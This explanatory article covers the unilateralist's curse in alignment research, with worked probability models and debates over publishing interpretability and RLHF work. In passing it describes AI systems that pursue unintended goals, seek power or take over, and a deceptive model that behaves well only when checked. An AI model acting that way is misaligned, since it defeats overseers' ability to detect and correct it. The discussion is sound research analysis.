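# The unilateralist's curse in alignment research: who acts when researchers disagree whether a project helps or harms

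## What the curse is and when a research project falls under it

A harmful initiative is more likely to go ahead when more well-meaning actors can each start it on their own judgment. This tendency is called the unilateralist's curse. In AI alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, the initiative is usually a project to start or a result to publish. Suppose that five research groups, working separately, find the same training technique. It makes a language model follow its operator's instructions far more reliably, but it also makes the model better at long and difficult tasks. Four of the groups conclude that publishing would do more harm than good, because every AI company would use the technique to build stronger systems sooner, so they withhold it. The fifth group weighs the same considerations, decides that reliable obedience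 is worth the acceleration, and puts its paper online. The technique is now public despite the other four groups' decisions, so the group most in favor of publishing has in practice decided for all five.

Nobody in this example is careless or selfish, and the fifth group may even be right. The problem is that, over many such cases, some publications would do harm, and one group that misjudges the risk is enough to cause that harm. The more groups have the result, the more likely it is that at least one will make that mistake.

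The name comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), a working paper of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, which modelled the problem on the winner's curse in auction theory. When many bidders estimate the value of the same item, the highest estimate wins and is likely to be too high, so the winner tends to overpay. In the unilateralist's curse, the most favourable estimate also determines the outcome, although the actors want what is best for everyone, whereas bidders want the item for themselves. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) extended the argument with further cases from nuclear physics and biotechnology.

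One of their hypothetical cases is close to the dilemma of the five groups. Scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain. Publishing the discovery could help others prepare defences, but it could also give someone a biological weapon. Most of the team think the risk is too great. One member disagrees and mentions the strain at a conference, after which no one can keep it secret.

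Historical cases are less clear. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, reportedly remarking that a few of them could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. EA Forum's *Unilateralist's curse*, a topic page on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, gives the rabbits as a standard example. The case shows that one person can harm a continent, but it is weaker evidence for the curse itself because the story doesn't include how many of Austin's neighbours had considered importing rabbits and decided against it.

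The hydrogen bomb is a better example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each had chosen not to reveal it. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it. They accepted that the article might help other countries build the weapon, but argued that breaking a small security elite's hold over nuclear policy justified that risk. Several parties therefore held the same information, and only the magazine published it, with a considered public-interest case for doing so. Bostrom and colleagues thought it too early to say whether the magazine was wrong. Alignment researchers are often in the same position, because they must judge a publication years before anyone can see its effects.

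### How safety research can do harm

A project's *sign* is whether its total effect is good or bad. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) explains how alignment research can backfire, even though one would expect its sign to be positive almost by definition. The paper describes alignment research as work that makes AI systems less hazardous by addressing problems such as dishonesty and power-seeking.

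A researcher usually turns a safety goal into something measurable and then tries to raise the score. The score can rise with no change in the model's general capabilities, or it can rise because the model has become more capable overall. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the second effect, in which safety research unintentionally makes AI systems more powerful, a *capabilities externality*. Truthfulness is their clearest example. A model can become more truthful by being more honest, by expressing confidence that better matches how often it is right, or by getting more answers right. Only the last is plainly an advance in general capability, and a researcher who measures truthfulness as a single quantity may produce mostly that. Training on human preferences has a similar problem, since users prefer smarter models. A more intelligent system can avoid more failures but can also do more damage, so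 in Hendrycks and Mazeika's view a capabilities externality leaves it uncertain whether a project helps or harms overall.

Publishing research can also create an *information hazard*, which Bostrom (2011) defines in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom separates data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where a well-prepared developer needs only the general idea. Even facts already in print can create an attention hazard when someone points out which of them matter most. A group that withholds its code but announces that a certain method works has therefore removed only part of the risk, because a competent laboratory may be able to work out the rest.

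### How competent researchers reach opposite signs

A *threat model* is an account of how AI could lead to catastrophe, which a researcher uses to judge what work is useful. Two people can agree on everything a paper reports and still disagree about whether it helps or harms, because they fear different catastrophes.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, set out the most direct version of this conflict. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future AI that surpasses people in virtually all cognitive work. If such a system has goals its designers did not intend, it has a reason to gather power, because power helps with almost any goal, and it may eventually take control from humanity. The usual answer is alignment, which in the narrow technical sense means that the system tries to do what its designers or users want. But those people may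 want something terrible, and a powerful system that reliably carries out their orders would let them achieve it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws the same distinction, noting that misuse can occur even when the system does exactly what the user intends. So one researcher may work to make AI reliable in this sense to prevent it from taking over, while another thinks the same reliability would make a dictator's plan workable.

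Suppose a technique cuts the chance of an AI takeover by a tenth and raises the chance of catastrophic misuse by a tenth. A researcher who puts takeover at 20 percent and misuse at 5 percent expects the technique to remove two percentage points of risk and add half a point, so she concludes that it helps. A colleague who puts takeover at 5 percent and misuse at 20 percent expects it to remove half a point and add two, and concludes that it harms. They reach opposite conclusions even though they agree about what the technique does, regard the two catastrophes as equally bad, and have both done the arithmetic correctly.

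The conflict is not a reason to reject alignment research as a whole. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse, but that some approaches could in principle avoid doing so. They treat the balance as an empirical question whose answer depends on the technique and its setting. Researchers can also recognize the danger without concluding that the work does more harm than good. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that governments and companies could use alignment methods for censorship, but it rejects a halt to alignment research, arguing that badly aligned systems already hurt people and will be able to hurt more of them as they act with less supervision.

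Researchers also disagree about whether advancing capabilities counts for or against a safety project. Some hold that certain long-term safety problems can be studied only once systems are more advanced, which makes a project's contribution to capabilities tolerable or even welcome. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems don't require more advanced systems, and that the rest of the field will build those systems anyway. Researchers who accept this reply will count a project's capability gains against it.

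A *contested-sign project* is one that some informed researchers judge net good and others net harmful. Such projects are common because researchers have different threat models. People who share a threat model are likely to err together, which complicates the simple argument for the curse, because that argument treats each actor's error as independent. Five groups trained in one school of thought may behave more like one actor than five, while five groups with different threat models are more likely to include one that favors the project.

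### When a contested project falls under the curse

Disagreement over whether a project helps or harms produces the curse only in what Bostrom and colleagues call a *unilateralist situation*, where each member of a group can undertake an initiative, or spoil it, whatever the other members think. Some alignment work easily fits this definition, since many people could write up a theoretical argument or run a small experiment on a model that anyone can download. Very few could run an experiment that requires a leading company's unreleased model. Starting a project and publishing its results need to be considered separately. The same is true of gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population, because one laboratory could release an organism and another could release the instructions for making it. Only one group may be able to carry out an alignment project, but dozens of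 people may then be able to leak the result.

The actors do not need to know about one another. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that uranium fission released more neutrons than it took to start it, and saw that a chain reaction might produce an enormous explosion. He decided to tell nobody, though he assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments and could release the same information. When war broke out, he changed his mind because he feared a German bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set the British bomb project going.

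The actors must also share an aim. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good, but they leave open what that is, allowing for instance that the distribution of wellbeing might matter as well as its total. The actors still need a common standard, because otherwise there is no single value for them to misjudge. If one researcher cares only about human extinction and another cares just as much about harm to today's users, they may disagree about a project without either being mistaken. Much of the disagreement between threat models is about facts, such as how likely a takeover is, so the condition holds. The model applies less well to the part that is about values.

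When researchers share an aim but disagree about whether a project helps or harms, at least one of them is wrong. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the likelihood that the United States would use the bomb offensively. The curse matters most for modestly harmful projects, since nobody would mistake an obviously disastrous one for a good one. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, when a project's harm is as large as a typical error in judging it, four actors are enough to give it about an even chance of going ahead.

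The effects must also fall on people who had no say. In another of their hypothetical cases, twenty nations can each cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decline, one goes ahead, and the temperature drops by almost a degree for all twenty. An alignment project that merely fails does not meet this condition. It wastes its funder's money and some months of its authors' time, and other researchers have little claim to a say in it.

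Research projects are least likely to meet the last condition, that the value of the initiative does not depend on who undertakes it. Five groups deciding whether to post the same paper roughly meet it, because the paper does the same good or harm whichever group posts it. Building a deliberately deceptive model to study it does not meet the condition, because the risk is smaller for a group with strong security. In that case, the other groups' restraint is weaker evidence against going ahead, since they may have held back only because they lacked the means to do the work safely.

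The definition also covers cases where one person or body can stop what the others favour, a power called a *veto*. In Norse mythology, the god Baldr could return from the dead if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused and he stayed dead. Each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council has a comparable veto. Vetoes lead to the opposite error, in which good initiatives fail too often because the most pessimistic judge prevails.

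The curse is milder for reversible projects, but people still waste effort undoing mistakes, harm may occur before anyone notices it, and opponents can end up in a wasteful struggle in which one side keeps reversing what the other has done. Researchers often decide to start a project and to publish its results at the same time, but these decisions differ in how reversible they are. A group can abandon a project after a month if it begins to look harmful, but it cannot recall a paper that other laboratories have read.

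### Racing and ordinary bias

Competition between AI companies can also lead to harmful releases, but by a different mechanism. A company that releases a system early because it fears losing customers to a rival may fully agree with its critics that the release is bad for the world. Bostrom and colleagues note that self-interested actors can go wrong because their interests diverge from the common good or because they overestimate what they will gain from the initiative. Better information about the effects on the world would remove the unilateralist's curse, because all the actors would then agree on whether the release helps or harms, but it would not stop a race in which each company gains from doing what it knows to be harmful.

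Real decisions can mix the two. Scientists earn honours and prizes for being original and being first, so a researcher who sincerely believes that a result should be public may also want to be the first to publish it. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss teams who say they must build powerful AI before anyone else because their own motives are the purest. Even a sincere team like this is not a clean example of the curse, because it argues that the outcome depends on who builds the system.

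Bostrom and colleagues treat ordinary bias as a real risk, but one separate from the curse. If researchers are habitually too optimistic about their own projects, harmful work will go ahead even when only one of them is able to do it. Their model of the curse instead assumes that each actor is as likely to judge a project too harshly as too kindly. The curse arises because one favourable judgment is enough for a project to go ahead. A good project is lost only if every actor is too pessimistic, while a bad one goes ahead if a single actor overrates it enough. Adding actors makes the first outcome rarer and the second more common, even if nobody's judgment gets worse. If all the actors are too pessimistic to begin with, adding more may at first improve matters by offsetting that pessimism, but Bostrom and colleagues suspect that this is rare.

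## How the most optimistic actor comes to decide

Bostrom and colleagues model N actors who can each carry out the same project. The project's true value, V*, is positive if it does more good than harm and negative if it does more harm than good. None of the actors knows V*. Each forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent of one another and as likely to be positive as negative.

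Suppose the project is harmful, so that V* is below zero. An actor will mistake it for a good one only if her error is big enough to carry the estimate past zero, which means that the error must be larger than −V* (a positive number, since V* is negative). If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, the probability p of this mistake is

p = 1 − F(−V*)

She holds back with probability 1 − p. The project stays unstarted only if all N actors hold back, and since their errors are independent, the probability of that is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. In every other case somebody goes ahead. The probability P that at least one actor starts the harmful project is therefore

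P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so that about two thirds of estimates land within one unit of the truth, and that V* = −1. A single actor then mistakenly goes ahead 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is 58 percent with five actors and 97 percent with twenty, even though each of them judges as well as the single actor. Bostrom and colleagues write that the chance passes 50 percent at four actors, but the figure for four is 49.9 percent, so it takes five.

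The same formula gives the chance that other projects go ahead:

| True value V* | One actor | Five actors | Twenty actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 37% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 84% | 99.9% |
| +1 | 84% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The more harmful a project is, the less likely it is to find a backer. Among twenty actors, a mildly harmful project is almost certain to find one, but it does little damage. The expected loss is the harm multiplied by the chance that someone starts the project, a formula that Bostrom and colleagues give in a footnote to their working paper. For five actors, the expected loss is 0.42 at V* = −0.5, 0.58 at −1 and 0.22 at −2, and it peaks very close to −1. For twenty actors, it peaks at about −1.4, where it is 1.14. A larger group therefore starts more mildly harmful projects and is also exposed to worse ones.

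These values are meaningful only relative to the size of the errors. If everyone's errors were twice as large, the probability that at least one of five actors would start a project with a value of −2 would rise from 11 to 58 percent.

The bottom row shows how rarely a group misses a good project. A lone actor passes up a project worth +1 in 16 percent of cases, but five actors all pass it up in only about one case in ten thousand. For a bad project, the chance that someone starts it approaches certainty as N grows, unless the project is so harmful that nobody could misjudge it by enough to start it. In that case, p is zero and remains zero for any number of actors.

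Requiring a second backer helps a small group much more than a large one. With V* = −1, needing two favourable judgments instead of one cuts the chance that the project goes ahead from 58 percent to 18 percent for five actors, but only from 97 percent to 85 percent for twenty. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning on behalf of AI systems that may deserve moral consideration, treats the curse as the extreme case of a wider problem, in which any two or three members of a group can start something the rest think harmful. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) derives very different group attitudes to risk from polyarchy, organisation researchers' term for the rule under which one approval is enough, and from unanimity, under which every member must agree.

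The formula describes actors who trust their own estimate and act on it. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* stresses how much depends on this assumption, since an actor who considered that they might be the most optimistic member of the group would want a higher estimate before going ahead. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) studied whether people make this adjustment, using eight experiments with 1,518 participants. Some were AI researchers, doctors, lawyers and elected policymakers who responded to written scenarios, and others were laypeople who played economic games. The people who could make an event happen shared a goal but had different information about whether the event would serve it.

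Participants usually made the event happen too often. They went ahead when it looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, so they sometimes declined options that looked good. This reluctance reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. The simple formula may therefore exaggerate the danger when three or four laboratories weigh a grave decision, and be more accurate when dozens of researchers decide whether to post an ordinary paper.

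### The winner's curse

Economists knew the pattern from auctions. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described what happens when several firms bid for the right to drill on the same land. Thaler (1988), who credits them with the idea, assumes that the rights are worth the same to every bidder. In this common value auction, the firms differ only in their guesses about how much oil there is. A firm then tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose those it has undervalued. Its estimates may be right on average across all the tracts it bids for but too high for the ones it wins. *On Competitive Bidding* tested this claim with a formal model and found that it holds much more generally.

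Thaler suggests a classroom demonstration in which a teacher auctions a jar of coins and pays the winner in notes, so that the weight of the coins does not affect the bids. The average bid will very probably be well below the value of the coins, and the winning bid above it. The teacher profits because only the highest bid counts. General overconfidence cannot explain the profit, since the students as a group bid cautiously.

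According to *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, the winner's curse becomes more likely when there are more bidders and when they are more uncertain about the value. The formula for P depends on the same two quantities, the number of actors and the spread of their errors.

The cases differ in two ways. First, a bidder who overestimates the jar's value by a dollar may lose a dollar, whereas an actor who overestimates a project's value does harm only if the mistake makes a harmful project look beneficial. Someone who values a project at +3 when it is worth +1 has made a large error but still decides correctly. Second, an oil company that overbids loses its own money, so it has a strong reason to examine what went wrong, but the harm from a research result spreads over everyone, and the team that published it may feel very little of it.

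As a group grows, its highest estimate tends to rise further above the truth, because each additional estimate is another chance for an extreme error. With normal errors, the highest of five estimates is on average 1.16 standard deviations too high, and the highest of twenty is 1.87 too high. If a project's true value is −1 on the same scale, the most optimistic of five actors will on average estimate it at +0.16, and the most optimistic of twenty at +0.87.

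The average of the estimates, by contrast, becomes more accurate as the group grows, because errors upwards and downwards cancel. Its typical error falls from 1 for a single actor to 0.45 for five and 0.22 for twenty. If five actors pooled their estimates of the project worth −1 and followed the average, they would start it about 1 percent of the time, and twenty actors would do so about four times in a million. Bostrom and colleagues therefore describe the curse as the reverse side of Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, which shows that groups of independent and moderately reliable judges become more accurate as they grow. The twenty actors together have more than enough information to reject the project, but they start it 97 percent of the time when each can act alone, because the group then in effect uses only its highest estimate.

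### When the disagreement is about threat models

This model assumes that every actor estimates the same quantity with a random error. Alignment researchers more often disagree about which threat model is right, and Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that this kind of disagreement makes the problem worse. There are few data on disasters that are very unlikely but extremely harmful, so conclusions about them depend heavily on each person's theory. Actors then reach very different views about what to do, and the most optimistic view lies further from the middle. Armstrong includes future AI among these cases because it is a new technology with little regulation and a small chance of extreme harm.

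The model needs only a small change to cover such disputes. Take again the technique that makes a language model follow its operator's instructions more reliably. Under threat model A, the main danger is that AI systems will pursue goals of their own, and publishing the technique is worth +1. Under threat model B, the main danger is that people will use obedient systems to seize power, and publishing is worth −2. Suppose for simplicity that exactly one of the two is right. A team whose credence in A is c (the probability it gives to A being right) expects publication to be worth

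c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−2) = 3c − 2

The expected value of publishing is above zero only if c, the team's credence in A, is greater than two thirds. In general, that credence must exceed the possible harm divided by the sum of the harm and the benefit. If publication were worth −9 under B, a team would have to be more than 90 percent confident in A.

Ten teams have the technique. Nine of them have a credence of 0.5 in A, expect a loss of 0.5 and hold back. The tenth has a credence of 0.8, expects a gain of 0.4 and publishes. The average credence of the ten teams is 0.53, which gives publication an expected value of −0.41. Judged by that average, the tenth team should have held back, even though publishing is slightly more likely to do good than harm. A good outcome would not prove the decision sound, because the possible loss was twice as large as the possible gain.

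The number of teams matters here too. Suppose each team has a one in ten chance of reaching a credence above two thirds. The probability that at least one of ten teams does so is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* uses the same arithmetic for ten organisations that each judge a difficult intervention correctly 90 percent of the time. All ten judge it correctly in only about 35 percent of cases.

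Whether the teams should have used the average, 0.53, depends on why their credences differed. Averaging makes sense if all ten studied the same evidence and weighed it differently, since it evens out some of those differences. It can be badly wrong if they have different evidence. Suppose that all ten began with a credence of 0.5, that nine have since learned nothing relevant, and that the tenth ran an experiment whose result was four times as likely if A is right as if A is wrong. That result justifies a credence of 0.8. The other nine have no evidence against it, so when they hear of it they should also move to 0.8 and agree to publish. Here the optimist knows more than the others, and following the average would largely ignore the only evidence anyone has.

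The opposite is possible too, with the same ten credences. Suppose the teams all began at 0.6 and each ran an independent experiment. Nine found modest evidence against A and dropped to 0.5, while the tenth found stronger evidence for it and rose to 0.8. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts the combined credence in A at about 0.09, far lower than any single team's, because the nine modest findings together outweigh the stronger one. So the same ten opinions can support a pooled credence of 0.8, 0.53 or 0.09, depending on where the teams started and what each has seen.

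People can also count the same evidence twice. *A potential problem with group epistemics* describes Bob, who has reviewed the evidence about when AI will match human abilities. He then notices that Alice has become more confident that it will happen within twenty years, and becomes more confident himself. If Alice relied on the same evidence as Bob, her confidence gives him no new evidence. Similarly, the tenth team should not count the other nine teams' objections separately if all nine rely on one well-known paper.

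Auction theory also considers bidders who are better informed than others. *The quest for the perfect auction* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020) gives the example of dealers bidding for a raw diamond, some of whom have had more time to examine it. The economist Robert Wilson showed that the winner's curse is more severe when some bidders know more than others, and that the less informed should bid even lower or stay out altogether. A team that has run an experiment nobody else has run is like the dealer who has examined the stone, and has less reason to distrust its own high estimate. But the team has to judge for itself whether it is better informed, and a team that disagrees with nine others may find it easy to believe that it has seen something they missed, even if it hasn't.

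### When researchers make the same mistakes

The formula for P multiplies the actors' chances of holding back. This is valid only if their errors are independent, and researchers who share a threat model tend to make similar errors. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge in their working paper that real actors are likely to have overlapping information, and say that a model could include this but would be much more complex.

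Suppose, as an extreme case, that twenty researchers belong to two camps and that everyone within a camp makes the same error, so they all reach the same verdict on a project worth −1. There are then only two independent judgments, and the chance that someone goes ahead is 1 − 0.84^2, or 29 percent, compared with 97 percent for twenty independent researchers. In practice the overlap will be partial. If half of the variance in each researcher's error comes from a source common to all twenty, the chance is about 65 percent, the same as for about six independent researchers. Counting the people who could publish a result may therefore greatly overstate the risk that one of them will do so wrongly.

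Shared errors also make consultation less useful. The average of twenty independent estimates is almost never positive for a project worth −1, but with two camps of ten it is positive 8 percent of the time, because there are only two errors to cancel out. If all twenty researchers belonged to one camp, the curse would disappear, because the highest estimate would equal the average. They would still start the harmful project 16 percent of the time, and discussion among themselves would not reveal the mistake. They would also miss a project worth +1 in 16 percent of cases, compared with 2.5 percent for two camps. A field with several schools of thought is therefore more exposed to the curse than a field with one, but it is much better at noticing good projects and, if the schools pool their views, at rejecting bad ones.

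Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from people in different schools of thought. A comment under *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagines a population in which 90 percent take their opinion from one guru, while the other 10 percent follow many different teachers and all conclude that the guru is wrong. The smaller group has more independent judgments behind its view, though it has fewer members, because the 90 percent contribute only one judgment between them. The comment compares this with a method it attributes to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, which is to find forecasters who usually disagree and, when they agree on something, to be even more confident in it than they are.

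Nine teams holding back may therefore be strong or weak evidence against an alignment project, depending on how much their threat models differ. If the nine include people who fear AI takeover and people who fear misuse, a tenth team has good reason to reconsider. If all nine hold the same threat model, their restraint mainly shows that the project looks bad under that model, which the tenth team probably knew already. Unlike random errors, shared threat models also persist from one project to the next. A camp that thinks well of one project to make AI more obedient will probably think well of the next, so the same people may keep deciding for everyone else.

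### When there is no single value to misjudge

So far the actors have disagreed about facts. Threat models A and B lead to different judgments, but one of them is right, and publishing the technique has one true value that all the teams are trying to estimate. Researchers can also disagree about values. Suppose two researchers both have a credence of 0.6 in A and agree about everything that would happen if B were right. One counts that outcome as a loss of 2, so she expects publication to be worth −0.2. The other gives less weight to political freedom and counts it as a loss of 1, so he expects publication to be worth +0.2. No experiment on AI systems would settle their disagreement, and neither has overestimated anything.

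Auction theorists distinguish such cases from those with common values. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity. The dinner's value to one bidder doesn't depend on what others would pay, so the values are private. If the highest bidder learns that everyone else bid less, that is no reason to suspect a mistake, because the others were not estimating the same thing. Both the winner's curse and the unilateralist's curse require a common value.

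Even if researchers differ only in their values, a larger number of them makes publication more likely, because a larger group will probably include someone whose values favour it. Those who disagree may justly object that one person has imposed a decision on everyone, but they cannot argue that the most favourable judgment is probably too high, because there is no correct value to compare it with. Averaging the researchers' valuations would produce a compromise, which may be fair but is not a better estimate of a fact. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* classes such cases as negative externalities, where one party harms others without their consent, and warns that the remedies for the curse do not reliably work there.

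Most real auctions mix the two kinds of value, and most disputes about alignment projects probably do too. Someone buying a flat cares about its resale price, which is the same for everyone, and about whether she likes the floor plan. Similarly, a researcher's opinion of a project may combine a forecast of its effects with a view about how bad each effect would be. The argument for doubting the most favourable opinion applies to the forecast. Attitudes to risk also matter, because two teams with identical forecasts and values may accept different chances of disaster, and the less cautious team will then act more often.

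The value of a project can also depend on who carries it out. The deliberately deceptive model, for example, is safer in a group with strong security. Similarly, the amount of gas in a field is the same for every energy company bidding on it, but the cost of extraction depends on each company's technology. If the laboratory with the best security also has the highest estimate, its estimate may be right.

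The most optimistic group's estimate may still be partly wrong. Suppose five groups are considering a project that would be worth −1 if an average group did it, and that real differences between groups and errors in judging the project each have a standard deviation of 1. In about a quarter of cases, all five groups will judge their own versions of the project to be worth less than zero, and nobody will start it. When the most optimistic group does go ahead, its estimate will average about +1.04. On average, half of the difference between that estimate and −1 comes from a real advantage and half from error, so the true value of its version averages only about +0.02. A real advantage makes the highest estimate more trustworthy than in the basic model, but in this example the group that goes ahead expects a substantial gain and on average roughly breaks even.

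Differences in judgment between groups can also make the problem worse. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* argues that actors with poor judgment will act wrongly more often and will also make more mistakes in carrying out what they start. An actor whose errors are twice as large as the others' will mistake a project worth −1 for a good one 31 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for the others. If the same poor judgment leads that actor to store a dangerous model on a badly protected server, the project's true value in those hands is lower than −1. The group most likely to start the project by mistake would then also do the most damage with it.

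## Alignment projects whose sign researchers have disputed

Alignment researchers have argued in public over whether several lines of their own work do more harm than good. The disputes concern publishing discoveries about how neural networks work inside, training language models on human feedback, and, most recently, using a model's internal activity to guide its training. In each case, people on both sides worry about the same catastrophes. Their disagreement alone doesn't show that the unilateralist's curse was at work. That also depends on how many people could have acted, why the others held back, whether anyone could undo the step afterwards, and whether somebody else would soon have taken it anyway.

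### Publishing interpretability research

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a neural network produces its answers by finding the parts of it that do particular jobs. Developers train a network instead of designing it piece by piece, so they don't know in advance what those parts are. A deceptive model might behave well whenever someone is checking, but a researcher who could read its internal computation might catch the deception. The drawback is that an engineer who knows how a network works is also better able to improve it.

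An interpretability experiment might itself produce a more capable network, though by early 2023 nobody in the debate could name a case. Developers might also use interpretability tools to learn sooner whether a change in training has worked, and so try more changes in the same time. A finding might also give someone else the idea for a better design, as had already happened.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic described *induction heads*, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will follow again. If a story has introduced Anna Kowalski, an induction head helps the model write "Kowalski" after the next "Anna". In December 2022 another group presented H3 (Hungry Hungry Hippos), a way to build language models without relying on attention, the mechanism by which standard models relate each word to the others.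 Attention's computation grows with the square of the text's length n, while H3's grows with n log n. Going from a thousand words to a hundred thousand therefore multiplies the computation by ten thousand for attention but only about 170 for H3. The H3 researchers cited Anthropic's work on induction heads as a motivation, as did the designers of Hyena, a later system that built on H3.

In 2023, alignment researchers debated what they should publish, partly because of H3. Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, wanted the field to become large and include academics who find more capable AI exciting, though he accepted that this would do some harm. He thought that a rule of never helping capabilities was unrealistic, and that trying to trace every indirect effect of a finding would paralyse researchers, especially newcomers, who in his view already worried far too much. He preferred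 to ask whether a result would directly help someone build stronger models without improving their understanding of how the models work.

Stephen Casper doubted that interpretability was the right category to argue about. Many techniques that make a network easier to understand also make it perform worse, so a company that wants the most capable model has little use for them. Casper thought human-feedback training deserved scrutiny more than interpretability did, because it was already changing the world. He and Nanda agreed that it is often better not to start a project that is too dangerous to publish.

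Lucius Bushnaq thought interpretability had done little harm only because it did not yet work well. He guessed that reliably detecting deception would require understanding networks well enough to write a language model about as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by hand and without any training. Anyone who understood networks that well could probably also build far stronger ones. Nate Soares wanted a thriving interpretability community that shared its findings only among members who had promised not to use them to advance capabilities.

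Nanda also expected successful interpretability to help both alignment and capabilities, and he thought it far better on balance than most capabilities work. The disagreement was about how large the two effects would be once the field succeeded, and no one could tell that from its modest results so far.

Critics of publication also argued that improving a model is easier than aligning it and that far more people work on improving it, so any general discovery about networks will mostly help capabilities. One reply was that capabilities work may be easier because there are already many ways to do it, in which case another adds little. If capabilities researchers have a hundred workable ideas and alignment researchers have four, a finding that gives each field one more adds 1 percent to the capabilities total and 25 percent to the alignment total. The critics could still be right if the new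 capabilities idea is much better than the rest. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, was such an idea.

If a few findings do most of the good and most of the harm, a record without serious harm is weak evidence of safety. Suppose that one interpretability paper in a hundred does serious harm. The chance that twenty papers include no harmful one is then 82 percent. If the true rate is one in a thousand, the chance is 98 percent. Because these chances are so close, researchers can learn little from twenty harmless papers about which rate is correct.

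Defenders of publication thought H3 showed less than the critics believed. They said other papers had also credited interpretability with improvements, but none of those improvements had reached the best models. Most extra structure built into neural networks loses its advantage once developers use more computation and data, though attention and a handful of other components are exceptions. The defenders made this argument in 2023, at most about a year after the H3 paper, when it was too early to know which designs would last. They also conceded that a single lasting advance could matter a great deal. The critics answered that interpretability had produced just as few lasting improvements in alignment. The best candidate was a technique that changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity while it runs.

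Later work has made it harder to argue that interpretability doesn't help capabilities. Potts writes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that sustained study of attention has led to numerous fundamental improvements. But he counts informal and improvised analysis as interpretability, whereas the 2023 debate was mostly about the more ambitious goal of reverse-engineering networks. His examples therefore don't show that reverse-engineering has improved the best models. Much of the work he has in mind presumably came from people who were already trying to build better models, so it is weak evidence about what alignment researchers add to capabilities by publishing.

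The public research agenda *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) includes a section on using interpretability to improve how models train and run. Nanda, Casper and Bushnaq all co-wrote it, two years after they had disagreed about how freely to publish. Bushnaq may still have thought some findings too dangerous to release, but the field as a whole had chosen to publish openly.

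The evidence for the benefits is also thin. In early 2026 Nanda still did not trust any available lie detector for language models. Anthropic had begun to include interpretability results in its safety reports, but he regarded them as experimental. If interpretability has so far done little for either alignment or capabilities, its total effect is probably small, and researchers can reasonably disagree about its sign.

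The dispute is only partly an instance of the unilateralist's curse. It fits because anyone who can download a model and has some computing power can study its internals, and nobody can take back a finding once it is published. But the critics of Anthropic's publication do not appear to have had the same result and withheld it; they judged it after it was published. Researchers outside alignment also study how networks work, so someone else would probably have described induction heads before long, and the designers of H3 might have arrived at their design without that description.

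The curse applies more directly to later discoveries about freely available models, because several groups can make the same discovery independently. When much of the field favours publication, a group that withholds a finding out of caution has little reason to expect it to stay unpublished.

### Training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, so that it gives answers they would rate highly. It became a standard way to turn a raw language model, which only continues a text, into an assistant. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his part in developing RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020.

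Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he spoke to, and many in alignment, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. He expected the simple version of this training to run into difficulties eventually, because people struggle to judge the consequences of complicated actions and a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. But he doubted that many people would take those failures seriously until someone had built it. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, need the same machinery.

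Critics within the safety community objected that RLHF makes AI more useful and profitable, and so brings dangerous systems closer. Some also feared that it hides a model's faults without removing them. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF when they want to study those faults, and that if companies didn't have RLHF, they would cover the faults up with cruder methods. He thought that slowing AI down by keeping it unhelpful would partly backfire, because people would take longer to notice what the systems could do, and progress would be more sudden once they did. He also expected most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers could study systems close to the dangerous ones. He estimated that these effects cancel most of the benefit of a delay.

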